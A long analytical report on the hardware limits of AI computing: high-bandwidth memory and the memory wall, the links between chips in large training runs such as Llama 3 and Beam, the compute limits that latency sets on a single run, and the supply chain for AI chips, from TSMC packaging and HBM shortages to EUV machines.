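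HBM is also harder to make. The vertical connections take up space, so SK Hynix's DDR4 dies hold 85% more bits per square millimetre than its HBM3 dies. Adding layers also increases the chance of a fault. If each layer bonds correctly 99% of the time, about 92% of 8-layer stacks will work, but only 89% of 12-layer ones. Memory tolerates heat poorly, and Patel and colleagues describe HBM failures as the leading cause of GPU failures. These difficulties contribute to high prices and tight supply.

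### From the H100 to Rubin

The table shows the memory of NVIDIA's recent chips, with figures from SemiAnalysis, Matsuoka and NVIDIA. The last two columns apply the roofline model to 8-bit arithmetic.

| Chip | HBM capacity | Bandwidth | Balance point (FLOP per byte) | Single-user limit, 70-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022) | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 591 | 48 tokens/s |
| H200 (2024) | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 412 | 69 tokens/s |
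| Blackwell (2024) | 180–192 GB | 8 TB/s | 625 | 114 tokens/s |
| Blackwell Ultra (2025) | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 625 | 114 tokens/s |
| Rubin (2026) | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | 911 | 274 tokens/s |

Not all of this memory is available to users. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists 268 GB as usable on Blackwell Ultra. Rubin's bandwidth is lower than the 22 TB/s that Tom's Hardware reported when NVIDIA launched the chip in January 2026.

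Comparing the H100 and H200 comes close to isolating the effect of memory. IFP, a Washington think tank, points out that both contain the same logic die, so the H200 runs models better because it has more and newer HBM. In the 70-billion-parameter example, the H200 has 71 GB left after loading the model, compared with 10 GB on the H100. It can hold 52 short conversations instead of seven, and its total output can be about six times as high, although its peak speed is the same. The gap is this wide only because the model nearly fills an H100. In servers with eight chips, the H200s would hold a little under twice as many conversations as the H100s.

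Rubin has 2.4 times the memory bandwidth of Blackwell Ultra but the same capacity. It can therefore generate text faster for each user, but it can't hold more or longer conversations in memory.

### The memory wall

In 1995 William Wulf and Sally McKee warned of a "memory wall", because processor speed and memory speed were both growing exponentially but at different rates. Gholami and colleagues found that over 20 years, the peak speed of server hardware grew 3.0-fold every two years, while memory bandwidth grew 1.6-fold and the bandwidth of links between chips grew 1.4-fold. Over the whole period, arithmetic became about 60,000 times faster and memory about 100 times faster. Part of such a gap could come from chips moving to less precise numbers, but Ma and Patterson also find a gap at fixed precision. The 64-bit speed of NVIDIA's GPUs rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while their memory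 bandwidth rose 17-fold.

Bandwidth has grown faster since then. It rose 5.7-fold in the four years from the H100 to Rubin, or 2.4-fold every two years. Each memory stack became about 3.6 times faster, and Rubin uses eight stacks instead of the H100's five. Arithmetic speed at 16 bits rose only fourfold over the same period, so memory now limits 16-bit work a little less. At 8 bits, arithmetic speed rose 8.8-fold, which raised the balance point by about half. On the older trend, the balance point would have risen 3.5-fold.

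The memory wall is therefore still rising for low-precision work, but more slowly. Memory capacity has lagged further behind. Li and colleagues calculate that arithmetic speed per gigabyte of memory increased about 34-fold from NVIDIA's V100 to its Blackwell generation, while models came to need more memory per FLOP.

Peak FLOP/s is thus a poor guide to how much text the world's chips can generate. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Jason Li (2026) built an index for Epoch AI that rates chips on their memory and links as well as their arithmetic. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that, by this measure, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold.

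### Ways around the wall

Model designers have already made the KV cache much smaller. In early language models, every attention head, a unit that processes information from earlier in the context, had its own keys and values. In Llama 3 70B, each group of eight heads shares one set, which cuts the cache by a factor of eight and lowers quality only slightly. DeepSeek's models compress keys and values together, which shrinks the cache by about a factor of ten. Storing the cache in fewer bits shrinks it further, but Matsuoka considers such compression close to its theoretical limit.

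Operators can also move caches out of HBM while users are idle. TrendForce (2026), a market research firm, describes an NVIDIA system that moves them in steps to the server's main memory, local solid-state drives and shared storage. Reloading them takes time, though. Ma and Patterson put a flash card's read speed at about 4 GB/s, so a 42.9 GB cache would take about 11 seconds to load from one card. Some operators run prefill and decode on different servers so that each stage gets suitable hardware, but they must then send the cache across the network.

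Another approach is to keep the model in SRAM, the very fast memory on the logic die. SRAM takes up so much area per byte that a large model has to be spread over many chips. Cerebras and Groq built chips to hold models in SRAM, but models outgrew them, and Ma and Patterson note that both companies later had to add external memory. Demand for quick replies has revived interest in these chips. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* report that leading labs are evaluating both companies' designs for tasks such as live speech, and NVIDIA now sells racks of Groq chips to work alongside Rubin.

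*High-bandwidth flash* would stack flash memory the way HBM stacks ordinary memory. Ma and Patterson estimate that one stack could hold 512 GB, about ten times as much as HBM4, and deliver data at the same speed. But each read would take microseconds to begin, the stack could use twice the power, and flash wears out when rewritten. The stack could hold a finished model's parameters, which don't change, but not the KV cache, which grows with every token.

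Engineers are also trying to bring arithmetic closer to memory. Processors built into the memory dies could get 5 to 10 times the bandwidth per watt, but they would reduce memory density, and programmers would have to split a model into pieces of 32 to 64 MB that rarely exchange data. Ma and Patterson prefer to keep logic and memory on separate dies and stack one on the other, which avoids most of the programming problem but makes the chip harder to cool.

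The Microsoft design would instead give several chips a large shared pool of the type of memory used in phones. In simulations, four GPUs with the pool matched or beat eight H200s and needed up to 93% less memory of their own. The design would require a new bridge chip and software that fetches each piece of data just before a GPU needs it.

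## What do the links between chips limit when thousands work on one job?

A single chip is too slow to train a large model and has too little memory to hold it. Meta used 3.8×10^25 FLOP to train Llama 3 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). One H100 doing 400 trillion useful FLOP/s, roughly what Meta got from each of its chips, would need about 3,000 years to do that. The parameters alone take up 810 GB at 2 bytes each, about ten times an H100's memory.

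Developers divide the work among many chips, which have to exchange results as they go. An H100 reads its own memory at 3,350 GB/s, but it sends data to another chip in the same server at 450 GB/s at most, and to one in a different server at about 50 GB/s. These links limit how finely developers can divide a job, because chips with too small a share of the work spend more time waiting for data than calculating.

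### Four ways to divide a model

Training runs in steps. In each step, the chips process a *batch* of text, often several million tokens, work out a correction for every parameter (its *gradient*) and update the parameters. The next step normally can't start until the update is complete. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, list four ways to divide the work within a step:

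| Method | What each chip gets | What it sends | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | a copy of the model and part of the batch | gradients | once per step |
| Tensor parallelism | part of every matrix | partial results | after every one or two multiplications |
| Pipeline parallelism | some of the layers | the results of its last layer | whenever a piece of the batch moves to the next chip |
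| Expert parallelism | some of the experts | each token's intermediate results, out and back | in every layer with experts |

Tensor parallelism needs the fastest links. In a model with more than a hundred layers, the chips combine partial results hundreds of times for each piece of the batch, and the next multiplication usually can't start until they finish combining them.

Pipeline parallelism sends little data, but the later chips stand idle until the first piece of the batch reaches them. With S stages and a batch cut into m pieces, the simplest schedule gives:

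idle share = (S − 1) ÷ (S − 1 + m)

With 16 stages and 16 pieces, the chips are idle 48% of the time. Using 64 pieces cuts that to 19%, but smaller pieces make each multiplication less efficient. Newer schedules postpone some of the gradient work to fill the idle time, which takes extra memory.

Plain data parallelism wastes memory because each chip stores a complete copy of the model. Under *full sharding*, each chip stores only a slice of the parameters and collects the rest shortly before it needs them. Fan, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* that this moves at least 1.5 times as much data as plain data parallelism. Full sharding slowed the training of a model called Solar Open as its developers added servers. According to *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), training speed, evidently measured per chip, fell from 5,500 tokens a second on 16 servers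 to 4,267 on 60. The developers regained speed with a hybrid method, in which each smaller group of chips holds a full set of slices and does most of its collecting within the group.

Large runs combine several methods of splitting the work. Each method's traffic grows with the number of ways it splits the work, but the number of chips is the product of all the splits, so several modest splits create less traffic than one extreme split. Most of Llama 3 405B's training used 8-way tensor, 16-way pipeline and 128-way data parallelism, for a total of 8 × 16 × 128 = 16,384 chips.

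### What one exchange costs

The exchange of gradients in data parallelism is the easiest to calculate. A model with 70 billion parameters has 70 billion gradients, which take up 140 GB at 2 bytes each. The chips add them up in two stages. First, each chip takes charge of one slice, collects the other chips' values for it and adds them. Then it sends the finished slice to all the others. Each stage moves almost 140 GB into and out of every chip, so with N copies of the model:

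data moved per chip = 2 × (N − 1) ÷ N × 140 GB ≈ 280 GB

The exchange takes 5.6 seconds at 50 GB/s, the speed between servers, and 0.6 seconds at 450 GB/s, the speed within one server. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph show that the chips can't complete it by sending less data, although switches that do the adding themselves can roughly halve the amount.

The 5.6-second exchange matters more when the calculation is shorter. With a batch of 16 million tokens, a step needs about 6.7×10^18 FLOP. At 400 trillion useful FLOP/s per chip, 1,024 chips finish the calculation in 16.4 seconds and 4,096 chips finish it in 4.1, but the exchange takes 5.6 seconds in both cases. If the chips exchanged gradients only after finishing the calculation, the exchange would take up about a quarter of each step with 1,024 chips and more than half with 4,096.

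Developers hide much of this time by overlapping the exchange with the calculation. The backward pass produces gradients one layer at a time, so the chips can start adding up the first ones while they compute the rest. They can do the second stage, sending out the results, during the next step's forward pass. This hides the whole exchange with 1,024 chips. With 4,096, it shortens the step from 9.7 seconds to 5.6, but the links are the bottleneck because each stage of the exchange takes longer than the calculation alongside it.

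Splitting the gradients shortens the exchange further. If the eight chips in a server share one copy of the model through tensor parallelism, each holds an eighth of the gradients and exchanges 35 GB over its own link in 0.7 seconds. The chips must then constantly send one another partial results, but they use the faster links inside the server. Real exchanges take longer than calculated here because of congestion and the time each transfer takes to start.

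### From the rack to the next building

The fastest links join chips inside a server or rack. NVIDIA's H100 servers connect eight chips this way. Its GB300 racks connect 72 Blackwell Ultra chips, and each chip can transfer 900 GB/s in each direction at the same time. NVIDIA usually advertises the total, 1.8 TB/s. It doubled that to 3.6 TB/s for Rubin, the 2026 generation.

Between racks, data travels over Ethernet or InfiniBand, a network designed for supercomputers. The AI company Reflection trained its Beam model on GB300 racks connected at 400 gigabits a second (50 GB/s) per chip, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). NVIDIA's ConnectX-8 network cards allow 800 gigabits a second per chip. At these speeds, a GB300's links out of the rack are roughly 90–95% slower than its links within it.

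This drop largely determines where developers can use expert parallelism. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that, for its largest model, each GB/s of link speed lets a chip calculating at 6.1 trillion FLOP/s exchange expert data without slowing down. A 900 GB/s link is therefore fast enough for 5.5 petaFLOP/s, slightly more than a Blackwell Ultra chip's 8-bit peak, while a 50 GB/s link is fast enough for only 0.3 petaFLOP/s. This is why racks with 72 chips have made it much easier to spread a sparse model over dozens of chips.

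At these speeds, copper cables work over only a few metres. Longer links use glass fibre, with a transceiver at each end that converts between electrical signals and light. A large cluster needs huge numbers of these optical parts, which have also been in short supply.

Large networks also have several layers of switches, and the upper layers usually can't carry all the traffic the lower ones can send. In the Llama 3 cluster, groups of 3,072 chips had full-speed links among themselves but only a seventh of that capacity to other groups. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes the network Meta built for Llama 4, which joins more than 100,000 chips in several neighbouring buildings. This network raised the capacity to 1/2.8 of full speed, both between groups and between buildings.

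Delay also grows with distance. In Meta's network, a message takes 7 times as long to reach another rack in the same group as it does to travel within a rack, 15 times as long to reach another group, and 30 times as long to reach another building. Meta therefore keeps tensor parallelism on the fastest links and uses the longest ones mainly for data parallelism, whose traffic is large but can easily overlap with computation. Meta's own communication software also shortened Llama 4's training steps by up to 12% on the same hardware.

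Adding bandwidth between chips brings diminishing returns. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) simulated training a DeepSeek model on 256 chips, arranged in groups with faster links inside each group than between groups. With groups of 4 chips, linked at 300 GB/s inside a group and 25 GB/s between groups, 53% of the communication overlapped with calculation. Groups of 32 at 1,800 and 50 GB/s raised that share to 79%, but groups of 128 at twice those speeds raised it only to 81%. At that point, shorter delays would help more than extra bandwidth.

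### Llama 3 and Beam

Meta published an unusually full account of the Llama 3 405B run, and Reflection's report on Beam is among the most detailed for a recent run. The table's figures come from the main stage of training, except for Llama's lowest utilisation, which comes from a later stage that used long texts.

| | Llama 3 405B (2024) | Beam (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | up to 16,384 H100s | 6,144 GB300s |
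| Parameters used per token | 405 billion | 23.4 billion of 501 billion |
| Chips joined by the fastest links | 8 | 72, of which the run used 64 |
| Link to other servers or racks, per chip | 50 GB/s | 50 GB/s |
| Utilisation | 38–43% | 21% when running steadily |
| Useful FLOP/s per chip | 380–430 trillion | about 470 trillion |
| Interruptions | 466 in 54 days | 103 in 21.9 days |
| Productive share of the time | over 90% | 77% |

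When Meta doubled the number of chips from 8,192 to 16,384, the useful speed per chip fell from 430 to 400 trillion FLOP/s, so twice the chips did about 1.9 times the work. Meta attributes the drop to keeping the total batch size the same, which left each copy of the model with less text to process in each step.

Failures were a constant problem because one broken chip can stop the whole job. Of the 466 interruptions to Llama's training, 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours. Hardware faults caused about 78% of these, but switches and cables caused only 8.4%. A slow chip can also hold up thousands of others, and Meta's engineers wrote tools to find such chips.

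After a failure, the Beam run typically took about 10 minutes to resume and another 50 to get back to 95% of its normal speed. Fixes to fault detection and to how progress was saved raised the share of time spent on productive work to 92% for the last few days. Over the whole period, that share was 77% and the chips averaged 18% utilisation while training, so the run used about 14% of their theoretical capacity. The comparable figure for Llama is around 37%.

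The GB300's peak speed at 16 bits is more than twice the H100's, yet each GB300 did only slightly more useful work per second than each H100. The links between racks were no faster than Llama's, but Reflection doesn't say how much of the shortfall they caused. A sparse model like Beam also does less arithmetic than a dense one for each byte it moves, both in memory and over links. Software caused some of the loss too, because one small routine took up so many of the chip's cores that the communication programs stalled. Replacing it shortened each step by 10%.

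Fan and colleagues at NVIDIA measured more than twice Beam's rate per chip on the same type of chip, though the models differ and the number formats may too. Their 12,288 GB300s reached 13.0×10^18 useful FLOP/s, or about 1,060 trillion per chip, with a sparse model of 2 trillion parameters. Speed per chip fell only 2% when they went from 4,096 to 12,288 chips and increased the work in proportion. They achieved this partly by timing each transfer so that parameters arrive just before the multiplication that needs them.

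The number of chips is therefore a poor guide to how much the links will slow a run. ByteDance reached 55% utilisation on 12,288 GPUs, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). Engineers had to rework their communication software to train the Apertus model on 4,096 GPUs of Alps, a Swiss supercomputer. Their account, *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026), concludes that communication limits such training more than peak arithmetic speed does.

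### How large can a single run get?

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph argue that data movement and delay limit the size of any run that must finish in a fixed time, and they calculate two thresholds for a three-month run.

The first, at about 2×10^28 FLOP, comes mainly from bandwidth. A larger run needs more chips to finish on time, so each chip gets a smaller block of every matrix multiplication. The arithmetic in a block depends on its volume, while the data it exchanges depends on its surface area. Halving all three sides therefore cuts the arithmetic by a factor of eight but the data by only a factor of four. Eventually the transfers take longer than the calculation, and utilisation falls below 80% of what a single chip can sustain. Developers can still scale further by adding chips, but each one contributes less.

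The second threshold, at about 2×10^31 FLOP, comes from delay, and no number of chips can overcome it. Suppose a developer trains a model with P parameters on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, in batches of B tokens. This takes 20P ÷ B steps. In each step, data has to pass through all L layers forward and back, with two multiplications per layer in each direction. If a multiplication and its exchange take at least a time t, then:

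training time ≥ (20P ÷ B) × 4 × L × t

The paper assumes batches of 4 million tokens, 100 layers and a delay of 9 microseconds. Each step then takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, so a three-month run can train a model with at most about 440 trillion parameters, which requires roughly 2×10^31 FLOP. This compute limit grows with the square of the ratio of batch size to step time, so batches four times larger would raise it 16-fold. The analysis is optimistic because it also assumes that no chip fails.

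No known training run is large enough to test either threshold. GPT-6 Astra used an estimated 9.4×10^26 FLOP, about a twentieth of the first threshold. If training compute grows fivefold a year, developers would reach that threshold in about two years, but several of the assumptions behind it are already out of date.

The first is the hardware. The figure of 2×10^28 is for servers with eight H100s. In the paper's simplified formula, this threshold is proportional to:

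(link speed)⁴ × (memory bandwidth)² ÷ (arithmetic speed)⁴

Faster arithmetic therefore lowers the threshold unless the links keep up, which is why the H100's threshold in the paper is lower than the older A100's. If a whole GB300 rack replaces an H100 server in the formula, with 50 GB/s per chip between racks, the threshold rises about tenfold, to 2×10^29 FLOP. This estimate is very rough because the formula contains fourth powers. Even faster links might not raise the threshold much further. In the paper's full simulation, H100s all linked to one another at server speed reached only 4×10^29 FLOP before delay became the main problem.

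Batches have also grown. Llama 3 used up to 16 million tokens per batch, four times the paper's assumption. Developers can't increase batches indefinitely, because beyond a certain size extra text barely improves each update. The most important unknown in the argument is how fast that size grows with the model. Epoch AI reports that a more favourable estimate of this growth, published a few days before the paper, would move the first threshold to about 3×10^30 FLOP.

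By contrast, the delay limit falls as developers train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, which takes more steps for the same amount of compute. The limit is inversely proportional to this ratio. If nothing else changed, Llama 3's ratio of about 39 would halve the limit, and Beam's ratio of roughly 1,000 tokens for each parameter in use would cut it about 50-fold.

Together, these changes make 2×10^28 FLOP look too low for hardware bought in 2026, perhaps by a factor of ten or more. The delay limit is harder to revise because larger batches raise it and longer training lowers it.

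### Training across several sites

A developer who can't get enough power or space at one site may want to spread a training run across several. Epoch AI assumed this in its forecast for 2030, since distant data centres can draw on different power networks.

Data parallelism makes it feasible to train one model across distant sites. Suppose two sites train a model with 2 trillion parameters together. Each site adds up its own gradients and sends the total, 4 TB at 2 bytes per gradient, to the other. Doing this once every 10 seconds takes 400 GB/s in each direction, which only eight 400-gigabit links like those on Beam's chips could carry. Light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 km through fibre, which hardly matters in a 10-second step. Tensor parallelism would not work over such a distance, because the delay would occur hundreds of times per step. Google trained Gemini Ultra across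 several data centres in 2023, using data parallelism between its large groups of chips.

Spreading chips across distant sites does not raise the limit set by delay. Near that limit, a training step would last 3.6 milliseconds, less than a signal needs to travel 1,000 km. Distant sites could then work together only if they exchanged results less often than once per step. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind published in 2023, each group of chips trains alone for hundreds of steps before the groups combine their changes. In the original tests, this matched ordinary training with about 500 times less communication, but the models were small.

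Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out because much of the work is generating text. When Reflection trained Beam this way on about 10,500 chips, four to five chips generated the model's attempts at tasks for every chip that updated its parameters. The generating chips work in many separate groups, which need updated parameters from time to time but don't have to exchange gradients. As developers put more of their compute into reinforcement learning, a smaller share of their total compute depends on fast links between all the chips.

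## What limits how many AI chips can be made?

Recent growth in AI computing capacity has come mostly from more chips and partly from faster ones. Production depends on a short chain of factories, most of them in Taiwan and South Korea, and a shortage at any step delays finished chips.

### From wafer to server

Most AI chips start as a silicon wafer at TSMC. A 300 mm wafer has room for about 60 dies of the maximum size, some of which will have defects. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes the logic dies about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages them about 8 weeks before. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in their own factories, and the memory stacks have to be ready when packaging begins.

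TSMC's packaging process is called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). TSMC places the chips on the interposer, which is a silicon wafer, then mounts the result on an ordinary base called the substrate (Patel, 2021, *Advanced Packaging Part 1*). The contacts are about 50 micrometres apart, compared with 150 to 200 in conventional packaging, so roughly 16 times as many fit in the same area.

Server makers such as Hon Hai and Wistron then mount the packages on printed circuit boards with CPUs, ordinary memory and power supplies, and connect the racks with cables and optical transceivers.

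| Step | Main suppliers | Share of supply | When a chip needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | 100% | before the factory can open |
| Logic wafers, 3–5 nm | TSMC | about 90% | about 16 weeks before shipment |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | nearly all, between the three | at least 8 weeks before shipment |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | about 90% | about 8 weeks before shipment |

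Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares supplier concentration at these steps using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of all suppliers' percentage market shares. A market with one supplier scores 10,000, and one with four equal suppliers scores 2,500. US regulators consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Leading-edge lithography scores 10,000, advanced packaging 8,100 and HBM 4,174, whereas cloud computing scores 1,410.

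Akimitsu argues that the main danger in such markets is losing the input altogether, because a higher price for a small input barely changes the cost of the final product. This is true of a metal like gallium, but less so of HBM, which made up about two thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components by the end of 2025.

### Who used the components in 2025

Epoch AI has estimated the share of the world's logic, memory and packaging supply that goes to the four leading US designers of AI chips: NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon. It first infers how many chips each company made, mainly from revenue and prices. It then multiplies this by the amount of each component in each type of chip, allows for defective units, and divides by the world's total supply.

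Total supply is also an estimate. For logic, Epoch AI divides TSMC's revenue from each process node by an estimated wafer price, then scales up the result to include other manufacturers. This gives 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers for the chips produced in 2025. Because of manufacturing delays, these wafers date from about September 2024 to August 2025. TSMC doesn't report packaging volume, so Epoch AI uses analysts' figures and gets about 600,000 wafers. It measures HBM in dollars, starting from Micron's statements about the size of the market, and gets $31.6 billion.

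By this method, the four designers used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) puts packaging lower, at 80–85%, and logic at about 11%. Both packaging figures depend on outside estimates of TSMC's capacity, so the difference is not surprising. Epoch AI warns that its quarterly figures are less reliable than its annual ones.

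The four companies' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. HBM made up roughly half of component costs at the start of 2024, and its share then grew, mainly because newer chips carry more memory. These totals cover only the chips, not the racks, networks or buildings.

AI companies' high share of HBM and CoWoS packages does not by itself prove a shortage, because manufacturers make both almost entirely for AI chips, and AI companies would buy most of them even in a glut. Better evidence is that all three HBM makers had effectively sold out, and large customers reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and even its EUV machines. AI companies' low share of logic wafers is more informative, because it means they could still get more by outbidding phone and PC makers.

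### From packaging to memory, and on to logic

Packaging was the tightest step in late 2024 and early 2025, and TSMC responded by expanding. Analysts put its CoWoS packaging capacity at 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000–40,000 a year later and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025, almost a fivefold increase in two years.

As packaging became easier to get, HBM became the main bottleneck. New export controls had shut out Chinese buyers, but US designers were moving to chips with much more memory, and their demand more than made up for the loss. Epoch AI expects the HBM shortage to last through 2027.

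Logic was a milder constraint in those years but is becoming a serious one. NVIDIA's Rubin generation uses TSMC's 3 nm process, which phone and computer makers also want. TSMC already considered its own wafer supply the main bottleneck for AI in January 2026, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, a Chinese-language transcript of that month's earnings call.

The packaging expansion of 2025 only temporarily relieved that older shortage. In July, on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said packaging was so tight that "it limits my customers' growth". He welcomed a rival packaging technology, EMIB-T, because it would let customers buy more of TSMC's wafers.

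Packaging limits output partly because packages keep getting larger. TSMC now mass-produces packages five times the maximum area of a single die and is developing versions 9 and 14 times that area. By area alone, a 300 mm wafer has room for 16 packages of the current size but only five of the largest, and the round edge wastes some of that space. As designers put more silicon in each package, they use up packaging capacity faster than they would if packages stayed the same size. TSMC is working on a process that uses rectangular panels instead of round wafers, partly to control the cost of larger packages.

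Parts outside the package have also run short. An analyst on TSMC's October 2026 call described networking lasers as scarce. In December 2026, EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* reported that Broadcom had named optical components and printed circuit boards as limits on its supply. The article forecasts that wafers and packaging will stay tight through 2027 and 2028.

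### The shortage spreads to ordinary memory

HBM and ordinary memory (DRAM) come from the same companies and compete for the same factory space. CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* reports that all three large makers acknowledge favouring HBM. This reduces total memory output because HBM takes more silicon per bit. Han's *Memory suppliers lock down buyers as contract prices continue surging in 2H26* (2026) reports that the shortage had reached virtually every type of memory by June 2026.

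TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year* cites figures from the research firm Counterpoint showing that DRAM revenue reached almost $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 369% more than a year earlier, although shipments measured in bits rose only about 4%. The contract price of a common 16-gigabit chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026. Such a small increase in shipments despite much higher prices indicates that DRAM makers had almost no spare capacity.

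AI now directly increases demand for ordinary memory too, because AI agents run programs, search files and call other software on CPU servers filled with it. HBM revenue nearly doubled in the year to the third quarter, but its share of DRAM revenue fell that quarter because revenue from ordinary memory grew even faster.

The price of ordinary memory may weaken memory makers' reason to favour HBM. Counterpoint expects HBM4 to approach $4 per gigabit, or about $9,200 for the 288 GB on one Rubin chip. An ordinary memory chip at $48 works out at $3 per gigabit. If ordinary memory fits 85% more bits than HBM in the same area, as SK Hynix's DDR4 did compared with its HBM3, a given area of silicon earns about 40% more as ordinary memory, even before counting the cost of stacking HBM. The comparison is rough because it mixes generations and types of contract, but it suggests that AI companies will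 have to pay more to keep their HBM supply. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) gives a consistent forecast from TrendForce that contract prices would rise 15–20% for HBM and 10–15% for ordinary DRAM in the fourth quarter.

Makers of consumer devices have absorbed much of the shortage. Counterpoint found that phone and PC shipments fell about 20%. The drop also hurts companies that make phone processors. *Memory price surge hits smartphones, cutting 2026 mobile SoC shipments nearly 20%* (Wang, 2026) reports that shipments of these processors are down nearly 20% in 2026. PC brands are fitting smaller drives in mainstream models to save money. Samsung earned a record operating profit of about $80 billion in the third quarter, mostly from memory, while its mobile and network division made a loss.

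Forecasts for 2027 differ more on memory prices than on supply. The chairman of the memory company Transcend expects prices to level off, while TrendForce expects increases to speed up again in the first quarter. Almost nobody in the industry predicts a fall, and suppliers expect supply to stay tight into 2028. SK Hynix plans new plants in South Korea and the United States, but CSIS does not expect them to ease the shortage before late 2027.

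### Why a factory takes years

TSMC said in April 2026 that a factory takes two to three years to build, according to TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*. Pat Gelsinger, then head of Intel, said in 2021 that it takes four or five years to get a factory ready for production. A new process node takes longer. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, gives five to seven years for the company's 1.4 nm process, A14, which includes developing the technology, building the capacity and reaching high volume.

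A chip factory can take months to reach volume production after the building is finished. TSMC had finished its second Arizona factory by October 2026 and was installing equipment, but it did not expect volume production until the third quarter of 2027. Engineers have to install and adjust the machines, then find and remove sources of defects. Leading-edge processes have thousands of steps, and small errors add up. Patel describes a hypothetical process with 2,000 steps, each run to "six sigma", a quality standard that other industries consider very strict. A wafer of large server processors made this way would contain 4 good dies and 76 bad ones.

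Customers can't easily switch to another manufacturer during the wait, because a chip design depends on the details of one company's process. Wei says adopting a new technology partner takes about five years, including making test chips and preparing capacity.

TSMC can get some extra output sooner. It is converting 5 nm equipment to make 3 nm chips, moving work between nodes and trying to get more wafers from existing machines. But conversion reduces the supply of 5 nm wafers, and Blackwell chips use a process from the 5 nm family.

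### How many EUV machines does a gigawatt need?

EUV machines are slow to build because their parts are hard to make. Air and glass absorb extreme ultraviolet light, so the machine has to guide it through a vacuum with extremely smooth mirrors. It produces the light by firing a powerful laser at tiny drops of tin tens of thousands of times a second. Few companies can make these mirrors and lasers, and ASML can't build more machines until those suppliers expand too. An analyst on TSMC's July call said that ASML had just announced an expansion of its EUV capacity for 2028.

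We can roughly estimate how many chipmaking machines AI needs by counting the dies in its chips. NVIDIA's plan of 40,000 Rubin chips for a 100-megawatt site implies 400,000 for a gigawatt. Each chip has two large logic dies and eight 12-layer memory stacks, so a gigawatt requires 800,000 logic dies and 38.4 million memory dies.

Suppose that a wafer provides 40 good logic dies or 400 usable memory dies, and that a logic wafer needs 20 EUV exposures and a memory wafer 5. Suppose also that one machine makes a million exposures a year. Then:

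logic: 800,000 ÷ 40 × 20 = 400,000 exposures

memory: 38.4 million ÷ 400 × 5 = 480,000 exposures

One machine would take a little less than a year to make all 880,000 exposures. At half that speed, it would take almost two machines to do the same work in that time. CPUs, network chips and the base dies under the memory would add more exposures. These assumptions are illustrative, but each gigawatt of chips made in a year probably requires between one and four machines. Memory needs about as many exposures as logic in this example, which helps explain why customers offered to buy EUV machines for a memory company.

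In 2025, the four US designers used about 12% of advanced logic, or some 400,000 wafers. Under the same assumptions, that would have kept roughly eight machines busy. A machine works for many years, so chip makers could produce the same amount of AI capacity every year without buying more machines. They need new ones because they are trying to produce much more each year, and because new factories for phone and PC chips use the same equipment.

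Other equipment is scarce too. In June 2026, Wei said that TSMC was short of machines for making advanced chips and that the equipment makers blamed their own suppliers (Wang 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). But in July TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said that the company prepared well in advance with its suppliers and foresaw no bottlenecks in its expansion plans. In October TSMC again described equipment supply as tight. The shortage evidently hasn't stopped the planned factories, but it makes it harder to add more.

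### TSMC's expansion at the end of 2026

TSMC raised its planned investment for 2026 from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion. About 70–80% of the money goes to advanced processes, and 10–20% to packaging, testing, mask making and other items. The company expects to spend much more over the next three years than over the last three.

张, in *台积电法说会*, reproduces the October call in Chinese. Wei said then that TSMC had almost 20 factories under construction. It plans 13 factories for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan over the next few years, and five or six abroad. TSMC used to stop expanding a process node once it had reached its planned capacity, but it is now adding 3 nm factories years after that process entered production:

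| New 3 nm factory | Planned start of volume production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | first half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second factory | third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, a further factory | first half of 2028 |
| Japan, second factory | 2028 |

TSMC also expects to more than double its yearly capacity for 2 nm chips in 2027. In July it raised its planned investment in Arizona by $100 billion to $265 billion, without giving a schedule. It is considering Texas as another site and is in talks about running Terafab, a chip factory project started by Tesla and SpaceX.

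None of this will close the gap between chip supply and demand soon. TSMC expects supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026 (박, 2026, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*). Wei says the gap is still large, and that he can't tell whether it will widen or narrow in the longer term because customers keep raising their orders while TSMC expands (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*).

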